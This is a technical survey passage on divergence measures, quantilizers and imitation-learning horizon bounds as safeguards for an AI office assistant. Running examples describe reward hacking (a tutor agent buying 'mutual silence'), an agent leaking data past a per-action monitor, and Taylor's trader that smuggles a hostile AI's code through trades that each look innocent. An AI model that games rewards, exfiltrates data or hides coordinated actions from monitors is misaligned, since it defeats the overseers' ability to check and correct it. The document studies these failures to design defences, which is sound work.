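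*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the relative probability of two outputs after optimisation is their relative probability under the reference model times an exponential of the difference in their scores. If every ordinary run scores 0 and the theft scores 1, the probabilities of all ordinary runs shrink by the same factor and the probability of theft grows. This is the same imitator that reached the reverse KL limit in the previous section, so a budget of 1 nat gives a 5.9% chance of theft. If some ordinary runs also score well, the optimiser spends part of the budget on them.

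Much less goes wrong when harmless and harmful runs score equally. Some developers reward a model whenever an automatic verifier accepts its answer. Exponential reweighting then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If the reference model's answers are accepted half the time, no wrong answer can become more than twice as likely. But the share of accepted answers that are wrong does not fall either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no penalty based only on the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the training record would look identical if the right and wrong accepted answers swapped places. The paper also shows that audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct, can distinguish these two cases.

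As the previous section showed, reverse KL charges little for a small chance of a very rare outcome. Raising such an outcome x to a small probability p costs about

p ln[p / Q(x)].

The outcome's rarity affects the cost only through a logarithm, while the benefit to the optimiser is p times the outcome's full score.

An optimiser can also choose when to spend its budget. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply earned a middling reward. The agent had a budget of 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model for the whole conversation, and it spent most of this in its first few turns to establish mutual silence. Further silence then used very little of the budget, because the original model also assigned silence a high probability once the conversation had gone quiet.

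### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

In practice the score is often a learned estimate of what people want. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat this estimate as the true value of an output plus an error, and ask whether a KL limit keeps the error under control. That depends on how quickly very large scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0.

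If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there is provably a policy with an average score as high as one likes and a reverse KL as close to zero as one likes. One can construct it by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for a chosen constant c, while keeping relative frequencies unchanged on each side of the threshold. Runs above the threshold then contribute at least about c to the average. The reverse KL is at most roughly (c/t) × ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the reverse KL approaches zero as the threshold rises.

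For example, suppose the human's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. The average score is then 1.5. With c = 10, each policy below raises this average to more than 16.

| Threshold | Human exceeds it | Optimiser exceeds it | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

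If the tail were e^(−t) instead, the same manoeuvre would use about 10 nats at each of these thresholds. Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are light, bounding the KL always bounds the average score.

With heavy-tailed errors, the optimiser can earn a huge measured reward while its outputs are on average no more valuable than the reference policy's. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The construction shows a failure to help more directly than it shows harm, because the policy behaves almost normally in nearly every run. The policy would be dangerous if the runs with extreme scores were also extremely harmful.

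The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues add that training might not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring sequences also found none that would raise the average reward much with little divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

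Light tails alone do not ensure safety. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes true value grow without limit, but their result also assumes that the error is independent of the true value. They think real reward models violate this assumption, which would explain why other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation even though the tails look light.

### The chi-squared guarantee

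In the table above, chi-squared divergence rises as reverse KL falls. A chi-squared budget therefore rules out these policies, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Let f be any quantity whose average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1 when the human acts. Its average when the assistant acts is

Σ Q(x) [P(x)/Q(x) − 1] f(x),

which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to √χ². *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a closely related inequality. An optimiser with a chi-squared budget of C can thus raise any average by at most √C of the human's standard deviations. The scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.87, so a budget of 1 allows the average to rise from 1.5 to at most 2.37.

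Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this kind of control into a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy, the reward the system actually maximises, has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy. Measuring both gains in the reference policy's standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

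The bound follows from splitting the standardised proxy into r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimiser might get its proxy gain entirely from the remainder, but it cannot raise the remainder's average above √χ². With a correlation r of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the remainder can contribute at most 0.6 standard deviations of proxy gain, so any larger proxy gain must include some gain in true reward.

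This doesn't guarantee that a policy with such a gain exists. The firm must also know the correlation, and a sample of ordinary runs might miss a rare disaster that would change it. For example, a proxy that counts money in the firm's account may track good work closely across thousands of honest runs, none of which includes a theft.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, using occupancy measures mattered more than which divergence was used. The reference policy had a true score of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599. A KL penalty on the choice of action in each state gave −73.4, no better than the reference. Penalising occupancy measures gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In their language-model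 test, where action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81. That gap is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiments support chi-squared less strongly than the theory does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the guarantee to Rényi divergences of every order above 1. They prove that a fixed budget keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as the 1/t³ in the example. They also derive the optimal policy. For order α it multiplies the human's probability of each run by a factor proportional to

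(U(x) − t)^(1/(α−1))

if the run scores above a threshold t, and by zero otherwise. At order 2, which corresponds to chi-squared, the factor rises in a straight line with the score, where KL would make it rise exponentially.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on a reward model's scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which made the tails artificially heavy. A stronger reward model, not used in training, scored the results. As the policy moved away from the reference, these scores rose and then collapsed under KL divergence, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10.

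### Quantilizers

As the Rényi order α increases, the exponent 1/(α−1) approaches zero, so in the limit the probability of every run above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor. The result is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximiser. A quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's possible runs by score, keeps the best runs that make up a fraction q of the demonstrator's probability, and samples from those runs in proportion to their original probabilities. (From here on, q means this fraction, not the human's probability of the disaster as in the previous section.) With q = 1 the quantilizer is an exact imitator, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the demonstrator might do.

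Quantilizing is the best strategy under a strict safety condition. Suppose the designer does not know which runs are harmful, and therefore requires that for every possible non-negative cost function c,

average cost under P ≤ (1/q) × average cost under Q.

For a cost that is 1 for a single run x and 0 for all others, the condition becomes P(x) ≤ Q(x)/q. Since x can be any run, this caps the probability of every run. Conversely, if every run's probability is within its cap, multiplying each run's inequality by its cost and summing over runs gives the condition for every cost function. The condition is therefore equivalent to a max-divergence budget of ln(1/q).

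The optimal policy has the highest average score that these caps allow. If a better-scoring run is below its cap, moving probability to it from a worse run raises the average. The optimal policy therefore gives each run its full cap, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1. Since each cap is 1/q times the human's probability, this happens when the included runs have a total probability of q under the human. This policy is the quantilizer, except that the last run included may get less than its full cap.

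A quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion theft to at most one in ten million. An optimiser with the same reverse KL, 4.6 nats, could raise it to 25%.

The protection limits what a quantilizer can achieve. To get a result that the human produces by luck once in a million runs, the firm would need a q of about one in a million, and the chance of theft could then reach one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the firm quantilizes whole runs. If it quantilizes each action separately, the factors of 1/q can multiply across actions.

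Best-of-n sampling, a related method common in practice, draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be kept only if it appears among the n draws, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance. Carey treats true performance as the stated score plus an unstated part that the designer left out. The human demonstrator is assumed to average at least −k on the unstated part, so the demonstrations are at worst slightly bad in ways the score misses. The best strategy depends on what values the unstated part can take.

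| Unstated part of the reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit but no lower limit | Quantilizer |
| Has a lower limit but no upper limit | Exact imitation or full optimisation |
| Has no limit in either direction | Exact imitation |

If the unstated part can only subtract from the stated score, it is a non-negative cost, and the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average stated score minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, quantilizing has a better guarantee than imitation only if it raises the average stated score by more than 9. If the unstated part has a lower limit, the loss from full optimisation is also limited, and a compromise between optimising and imitating never has the best guarantee.

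Carey's experiments used two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a misleading score. Quantilizers beat full optimisers in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one control task, where the most successful quantilizer learned from the best 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, or about 38 runs. In pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so these results are better evidence about the method's practical difficulties than about the theorem.

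### Imitators without an objective

A pure imitator learns only to predict the human, so it has no score that theft could raise, and its errors might fall on any action. Suppose its total variation distance from the human is 0.01, and one millionth of the misplaced probability falls on theft. The chance of theft is then about one in a hundred million. With an optimiser at the same distance whose score favours theft, the chance would be one in a hundred.

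This is the argument that worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic for imitators. Cohen and colleagues lend it some support, noting that the simple, odd behaviours their reinforcement learner exploited are fairly unlikely in samples drawn directly from the imitator, and become a problem because the learner seeks them out.

The case for keeping the worst-case bounds is that they hold for any mistakes a network makes, whereas "not aimed at theft" is an assumption about those mistakes. In the last row of Carey's table, the designer can put no limits on the unstated part of the reward. Every departure from exact imitation could then be arbitrarily bad, because the unstated part might penalise the actions that the imitator takes too often. Mistakes can also all serve the same goal without any explicit objective, as they would in the imitator that Krueger worried about, which learns human planning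 without its human limits. A firm can also add an objective after training. If it runs a pure imitator a thousand times and keeps the run that leaves the most money in its account, theft can become up to a thousand times as likely as in a single run.

Worst-case bounds are the right ones for a system trained to score well, or one whose outputs are later filtered for high scores. For a pure imitator they are safe but probably very loose, and a tighter estimate depends on the share of its errors that lead to the disaster. Log-loss does not measure that share, which could be far below one in a million for an imitator that occasionally garbles a human choice and close to 100% for one that plans.

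## How per-step divergence adds up over a long horizon

The limits so far apply to a divergence budget for a whole trajectory. Developers mostly train and test imitators one action at a time, so at best they know a per-step figure. Each divergence measure has its own rule for turning per-step figures into a total. The examples below use a per-step limit of 0.0001 unless stated otherwise, and they keep the human's probability of losing the clients' money at one in a billion for every horizon.

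### KL divergence adds exactly

The chain rule can be applied repeatedly, to each action and observation in a trajectory. In a fair environment the observations contribute nothing, so

KL of the trajectory = Σₜ E[KL of the action at step t, given hₜ].

The sum runs over all T steps. E averages over the histories hₜ produced by the policy named first in the KL divergence, which is the imitator for reverse KL and the demonstrator for forward KL.

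Because the rule is an equality, adding up the steps gives the exact total divergence. The 0.044 nats from one invoice become 4.4 nats over a hundred similar invoices. After those hundred invoices, an observer who started with even odds would typically put the odds at about 85 to 1 that the assistant is at the desk.

At 0.0001 nats per step, reverse KL reaches 1 nat after 10,000 steps, which allows up to a 5.9% chance of a disaster that the demonstrator would cause with probability one in a billion. An imitator that is certain to cause the disaster has a reverse KL of at least ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats. The total reaches that level after about 207,000 steps, and from then on the budget no longer limits the chance of the disaster.

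Whether a limit on every step protects better than a 1-nat limit on the whole run depends on how many chances the imitator gets to cause the disaster. Suppose the disaster could happen at any of the 10,000 steps, and the human has a one in ten trillion chance of causing it at each. An imitator that diverges by 0.0001 nats at every step can raise this to about 5.9 in a million per step, or 5.7% over the run, so the per-step limit adds little protection. If only one particular action could cause the disaster, the same limit would keep the probability of disaster to about 0.001%.

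### Total variation and the first disagreement

For total variation, the rule comes from coupling, an argument in which both actors choose using the same random numbers. In the invoice example, the human pays at once with probability 0.10 and the assistant with probability 0.20. If both use the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the human pays at once when it is below 0.10 and the assistant does when it is below 0.20. They disagree only when the number falls between the two, which happens 10% of the time, and this equals their total variation. The same construction works for any two distributions.

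As long as the two actors agree, they share a history and can receive the same observations. If their total variation is at most δ after every history, they get through all T steps without disagreeing with probability at least (1 − δ)^T. In such a run the disaster happens to both or to neither. The assistant's probability of disaster therefore exceeds the human's by at most

1 − (1 − δ)^T.

With δ = 0.0001 this is 1% at 100 steps and 63% at 10,000.

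An assistant reaches this limit if, at every step, it has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing something the human would never do. Other assistants with the same per-step figure stay far below it. For example, if the human answers each letter by email or by phone with equal probability, and the assistant chooses email 50.01% of the time, the total variation between their records after 10,000 letters is only about 0.8%, because the human's own randomness hides such a slight preference.

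Coupling has a practical advantage over reverse KL. Both actors share the same history until they first disagree, so coupling requires only the average per-step difference on histories the human produces. Computing the reverse KL sum also requires the differences on histories that follow a disagreement, where there is no record of the human.

### Measures based on ratios

The probability ratio of a whole trajectory is the product of its per-step ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of the per-step logarithms. If max-divergence is at most ε at every step, the total over T steps is at most Tε. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves the corresponding rule for data privacy, where each "step" is a separate analysis of the same people's data, and gives an example in which the worst-case total equals the sum of the per-step bounds.

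Rényi divergences of orders above 1 add in the same way, provided the per-step limit holds after every history and not just on average. At order 2, the per-step limits on 1 + χ² multiply, so a per-step chi-squared limit of c gives a total of at most (1 + c)^T − 1 over T steps. This bound grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

The table gives the largest probability of disaster that each total allows when the per-step limit is 0.0001.

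| Measure | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| Reverse KL | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |
| Chi-squared | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47% |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Max-divergence protects almost perfectly for 10,000 steps, but it stops protecting at about 207,000 steps, the same horizon as reverse KL and chi-squared. A stronger measure delays most of the damage until shortly before that point.

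### Convert to total variation last

Someone who knows the per-step KL and wants a total variation bound has to apply Pinsker's inequality somewhere, and the result depends heavily on when. Adding first gives a total KL of Tε, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

√(Tε/2).

Converting each step first gives √(ε/2) per step, and adding these gives

T × √(ε/2).

The second figure is larger by a factor of √T. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, adding first gives 7.1% and converting first gives 71%, which the coupling formula lowers to 51%. The gap arises because the square root turns a tiny KL into a much larger total variation, and converting first takes the square root at every step instead of once.

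For a rare event, it is better to put the total divergence directly into the two-outcome condition for reverse KL than to convert it first. The total of 0.01 nats then limits the probability of the disaster to 0.08%.

Li and colleagues find the same effect in a different quantity, the error in the estimated benefit of a training update to a language model. The classical bound on this error grows as T², so it is useless for long responses. They derive one bound that grows as T^(3/2), using Pinsker's inequality, and another that grows only as T. For a response of T = 4,096 tokens, going from T² to T^(3/2) shrinks the bound by a factor of 64, ignoring constants.

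### Advanced composition

The worst case for max-divergence is very unlikely to occur. Suppose after every history the assistant's probability for each action is within a factor of e^ε of the human's, in both directions. With ε = 0.01, an assistant that faces the large invoice pays it immediately between 9.9% and 10.1% of the time. Over 10,000 steps the log-ratios could add up to 100 nats, and a bound that loose would guarantee nothing. But reaching that total would take 10,000 actions in a row that the assistant favours by the full 1%. In Steinke's example, which adds random noise to k published statistics, the worst case requires all k noise terms to be positive, which has probability 2^(−k).

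When the assistant acts, each step's log-ratio lies between −ε and ε, and its average is the reverse KL of that step, which is at most about ε²/2. The running total therefore resembles a random walk with a slight upward drift. The total drift grows in proportion to T, but the spread around it grows only in proportion to √T. This holds even though each step depends on the earlier ones, because the limits apply after every history.

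Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In the form that *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives, the total log-ratio stays below

Tε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2T ln(1/f))

except with probability f, which the analyst chooses. For ε = 0.01, T = 10,000 and f = one in a billion, the drift term is 1.0 nat and the spread term is 6.4, so the total is about 7.4 nats instead of 100. *Adaptive Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a version with half the drift, which brings the total to 6.9. Even this is not the best possible figure. In the comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition comes out about 30–40% above the exact optimum.

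To apply the result to the disaster, divide the disastrous runs into two groups. Runs with a log-ratio above 7.4 nats have a total probability of at most f when the assistant acts. Every other run is at most e^7.4, or about 1,700, times as likely as under the human. The disaster's probability is therefore at most

1,700 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁹,

or about 1.7 in a million. The same assistant has a reverse KL of at most 0.5 nats, and someone who knew only that would have to allow for a 3.1% chance. Steinke makes the general point that total variation and KL are not sensitive enough to unlikely bad events, while max-divergence is too sensitive to them. A limit that may fail with a small, stated probability is a compromise between the two.

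The advanced bound is smaller than the simple sum Tε only beyond about 42 steps. With the smaller drift term, it passes 20.7 nats at about 71,000 steps, compared with about 2,100 for the simple sum. Past 20.7 nats, a bound no longer limits the probability of the one-in-a-billion disaster.

The 1% limit must hold at every step, which is a severe requirement. If it can fail with some probability at each step, those probabilities add up, as the probabilities of disagreement do in the coupling argument. A one-in-a-million chance of failure per step comes to 1% over 10,000 steps, which raises the bound on the probability of the disaster by one percentage point. Nobody knows a human's probabilities to within 1% after every history, so the theorem is most useful when the demonstrator is itself a model.

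### When an early slip spoils the rest of the run

Total variation bounds the chance of any one event but leaves open how much harm accumulates after the imitator makes an error. Ross and Bagnell (2010) address this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, the source of the best-known horizon result in imitation learning. They point out that an imitator's own actions determine the situations it meets later, which ordinary supervised learning does not allow for. Let each action have a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε now be the imitator's error rate per action on histories that the demonstrator produces. They show that the imitator's total cost over T actions can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

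Coupling explains both factors of T. The imitator departs from the demonstrator at some point with probability at most Tε. After that, it may be in a state the training data never covered, and it can err at every remaining step, for a total loss of up to T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that the quadratic rate can occur and cite an example by Kääriäinen. An office version could be a ledger in which every entry belongs to the same one of two clients, and the assistant assigns each new entry by copying the entry above. On each entry, it switches to the other client by mistake with probability 0.0001. All later entries are then wrong until another mistake switches it back.

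| Entries | Expected wrong entries | If each mistake spoiled only one entry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2,839 | 1 |

At first, a ledger ten times as long contains almost a hundred times as many wrong entries. The growth slows later because, in the long run, at most half of the entries can be wrong.

For the one-off loss of the clients' money, the quadratic bound adds no new danger, since coupling already limits the extra probability of that event to Tε. It matters for harm that continues, such as months of misfiled records. (Costs that depend on a combination of actions, and not on a sum over single ones, need separate treatment.)

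Recovery can reduce the extra cost to the order of Tε. Ross and colleagues prove this by handing over control. Let the imitator act for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest, and compare this with a run in which the handover comes one step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step t. Suppose a wrong action there raises the cost of the rest of the run, with the demonstrator in charge, by at most u. The expected difference is then at most u times the imitator's error rate, and adding up all T handovers gives an extra cost of at most

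u × T × ε.

If the human can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant. If a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

In this version, ε must also be the error rate on the histories that the imitator itself produces. A human's ability to notice and correct a misfiled entry does not help if the assistant has never seen one and carries on copying. Ross and colleagues therefore propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator acts, the human states what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the developers add these answers to the data and train again. In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT, so a long horizon requires a great deal of human labour, although practical systems may need far fewer rounds.

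DAgger also lets a half-trained imitator make mistakes so it can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues observe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that earlier theory relies on environments that restart. A driving agent has such an environment if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. They give the example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client.

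Letting the learner ask the human expert for help does not by itself remove the quadratic rate. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, for tasks with a limited number S of states (distinct situations) and N runs of training, the worst-case loss is of the order of S × T²/N, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. In some of these tasks, the learner cannot recover from an error in an unfamiliar state, so asking after the error doesn't help. Under certain conditions, log-loss guarantees for whole trajectories avoid the growth with T because they do not start from a per-step error rate.

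Safety measures can create unfamiliar histories too. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) analyses a safety layer, which replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. The imitation error grows linearly with the horizon if the layer is present during training, but can grow quadratically if developers add it only afterwards. In the office, a filter added after training to block large payments could leave the assistant facing a refused payment and an angry supplier, a situation its training never included. The filter still blocks large payments, but the assistant's later behaviour resembles the human's less closely.

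The same mechanism affects reverse KL, even though the chain rule is exact. Suppose the assistant diverges by 0.0001 nats per step on familiar histories and 0.1 nats per step on unfamiliar ones, and that at each step it has a 0.0001 chance of moving permanently from familiar to unfamiliar histories. In a run of 10,000 steps, it spends an average of about 3,700 on unfamiliar histories. Its total reverse KL is then about 370 nats, but a tester who used only the human's histories would have predicted 1 nat. The problem would not show up in forward KL, which averages only over the human's histories.

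### How many steps an agent takes

Realistic office tasks already have long horizons. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from email and bank records. The median task takes a skilled human about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time, compared with about 30 steps on the older version of the benchmark. Runs in *Interlock* (2026) average 42 tool calls and 84,000 tokens, and the desktop tasks in *AgentHorizon* (2026) have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358.

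The table applies the running example to three *OSWorld 2.0* averages. The last two columns give the largest probability of disaster that reverse KL allows at 0.0001 nats per call or per token.

| Agent | Tool calls | Output tokens | Limit, per call | Limit, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 37,100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several calls at once | 597 | 150,000 | 0.42% | 75% |
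| Claude Opus 4.8, one call at a time | 191 | 259,500 | 0.14% | 100% |

An agent's total divergence is the same whether it is counted in tokens or calls, so counting calls does not make the agent any safer. By the chain rule, a call of 250 tokens that each diverge by 0.0001 nats diverges by 0.025 nats. A per-step figure therefore means little unless the step is specified. Many output tokens, however, are private reasoning, for which the human has no counterpart. If these tokens affect the world only through the calls that follow, the data-processing inequality lets a designer leave them out of the total.

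Most calls also change nothing outside the agent's own screen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two had an external effect. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Setting T = 2 would be a mistake, because the earlier actions led to the message. But the divergence between the agent's external actions and a human's, if someone could measure it directly, might be much lower than the total for all 98 actions.

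Published token counts can overstate divergence because they include input tokens, which are not actions and add no divergence. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, since an agent rereads its growing history at every turn. They also found that two runs on the same task can differ by as much as thirty times in total tokens. For reverse KL with a fixed per-step limit, the average length of the imitator's runs determines the total, while for max-divergence the longest possible run determines it. Under max-divergence, an agent that occasionally gets stuck and retries for hours can therefore use up a budget even if its typical runs use little of it.

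A job is a much longer horizon than a single task. If the firm's assistant completes ten tasks of 318 calls on each of 250 working days, it makes 795,000 calls in a year. The reverse KL budget that keeps the probability of the disaster below one in a million would allow about seven trillionths of a nat per call. Better training may not be able to get divergence that low. Li and colleagues report that the software for running a language model and the software for training it unavoidably compute slightly different probabilities, so even a model and its exact copy can diverge a little at every token.

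## Harm that depends on a pattern across many actions

An assistant can do harm without taking any single action that looks wrong. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that leaks data through three routine office tasks: it reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the firm.

They tested how well a checker catches such leaks when it judges each action without seeing the earlier ones. Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks several times each, and a second model acted as the checker. On 72 test runs, the checker caught 53% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38% of the harmless runs. A monitor that kept track of what the agent had already read and done caught 95%, with false alarms on 12%. The comparison probably favors the monitor, because largely the same rules drove the monitor and decided which runs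 counted as violations. Those rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what an email says, so a properly cleaned summary could still count as a leak.

A divergence budget can have the same blind spot. Suppose the firm's bank checks new account details overnight, so a fraud works only if someone changes a supplier's details and pays that supplier on the same day. The human does each on 1% of days, independently, and so does both on 0.01% of days. The assistant also does each on 1% of days, but always on the same days, so it does both a hundred times as often as the human.

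Measuring each action's probability given the history reveals the problem. Once the details have changed, the human pays that day with probability 0.01 and the assistant with probability 1, a ratio of 100. But even if a designer limits the ratio for every action, the product of the ratios over a whole run can be enormous.

### Quantilizing each choice or all of them together

Jessica Taylor illustrated this with two independent games. In each game, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The reference policy picks uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 12.5% samples from the best eighth of what the reference policy might do. It can do this for each game separately, or it can rank pairs of numbers by their total and sample from the best eighth of the pairs.

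If the quantilizer treats the games separately, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. The reference policy produces such a pair one time in 64, so if all the harm comes from those pairs, the quantilizer's expected harm is 64 times the reference policy's. If it instead quantilizes the pair, it samples from all pairs that total at least 1.5, which make up one eighth of the possibilities. No pair becomes more than eight times as likely, so the expected harm can rise by at most a factor of eight, whichever pairs are harmful.

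| Method | Average total score | Largest increase in any cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.00 | 1 |
| Each game separately, best 12.5% | 1.88 | 64 |
| Both games together, best 12.5% | 1.67 | 8 |
| Each game separately, best 35.4% | 1.65 | 8 |

The last row shows that separate quantilizing is safe enough if the designer allows for the multiplication. With two games this barely lowers the score, but the loss grows with the number of games. Over a hundred games, joint quantilizing at 12.5% raises the average total by about 4.8. Separate quantilizing with the same overall factor of eight must sample from the best 97.9% in each game, which raises the average total by only 1.0.

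Quantilizing each action separately at 12.5% would raise the total by almost 44, but it would make some sequences 8^100, or about 10^90, times as likely. Separate quantilizing is tempting for a designer who wants results that no human would reach. A hundred actions in a row, each from the best 1% of human actions, can lead to an entirely new outcome, but the guarantee for the best 1% of whole human runs no longer applies.

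### The stock trader

In Taylor's more extreme thought experiment, an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the reference policy decides by tossing a fair coin. A computer elsewhere writes a 0 to a file whenever the AI buys and a 1 whenever it sells. After a million minutes, nearly two years, that computer runs the file as a program. The AI's trades match the bits of a hostile AI's source code, so the computer runs the hostile AI.

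The AI makes each trade with probability 1 where the coin would have made it with probability 0.5. The per-step ratio is 2, which is a max-divergence of one bit, or 0.69 nats. The ratio for the whole trajectory is

2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030,

a total of about 693,000 nats. After only 30 trades the ratio passes a billion, at which point it no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. The coin's randomness is what leaves room for the message, since a reference policy that always bought would make any sale infinitely divergent.

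### Assuming that costs add up

The multiplication does no harm if the total cost is a sum of separate costs, each of which depends on one action alone. Suppose the games are independent and no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. Each action's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the reference policy's, and adding up the steps gives

expected total cost ≤ (1/q) × reference policy's expected total cost.

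The factor stays the same however many steps there are. In the two-game example, the limit falls from 64 to 8. Suppose a human's mistaken payments cost the firm $100 a month, and the cost of each mistake depends only on that payment. An assistant with a per-action ratio of at most 2 then makes mistakes that cost at most $200 a month, however long it works.

Taylor distrusted the assumption that harm is additive across actions because of the stock trader example. Under that assumption, the trader could do at most twice as much harm as a coin choosing the trades, yet it starts a hostile AI. Almost all of the harm comes from the correlation between trades, which an additive measure leaves out.

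Taylor did not think quantilizing each trade separately would lead to this outcome. Such a trader would pick whichever trade looked more profitable each minute, and the file would contain a hostile program only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. But a limit on per-trade ratios can't distinguish the two traders, since both make every trade with twice the coin's probability. Taylor left open whether some intermediate constraint could permit the ordinary trader and forbid the other.

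I find the coincidence argument convincing when the score for each trade depends on that trade alone. It is much weaker for a system trained on long-term results, because that training rewards harmful patterns that eventually score well.

### Limiting how often the system reaches each state

Even when total harm is the sum of the harm at each step, limits on single actions can fail if those actions change later situations. Suppose the human holds back all payments on 40% of days, at random, and suppliers stop delivering after ten such days in a row. On any given day, the chance that payments were held on all of the last ten days is 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500. An assistant that holds payments on 80% of days makes neither choice more than twice as likely as the human does, but it raises that chance to 0.8^10, or about one in nine. The firm therefore spends 1,024 times as many days without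 deliveries as it would under the human.

Laidlaw and colleagues observed something similar in their insulin simulation. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the proxy reward penalised the cost of insulin. Its individual choices stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost any penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward.

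Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to harm of this kind by attaching the unknown penalty to the states of a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let V(s) be the fraction of time a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The designer assumes the reference policy's average penalty is at most η, but does not know which states carry it, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case.

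As with whole runs, the worst case is a penalty concentrated on the state with the largest ratio V_new(s)/V_ref(s). The worst-case performance is therefore

average reward − η × maxₛ [V_new(s) / V_ref(s)].

The logarithm of the largest ratio is the max-divergence between the two policies' state visits, and this replaces the max-divergence between whole trajectories.

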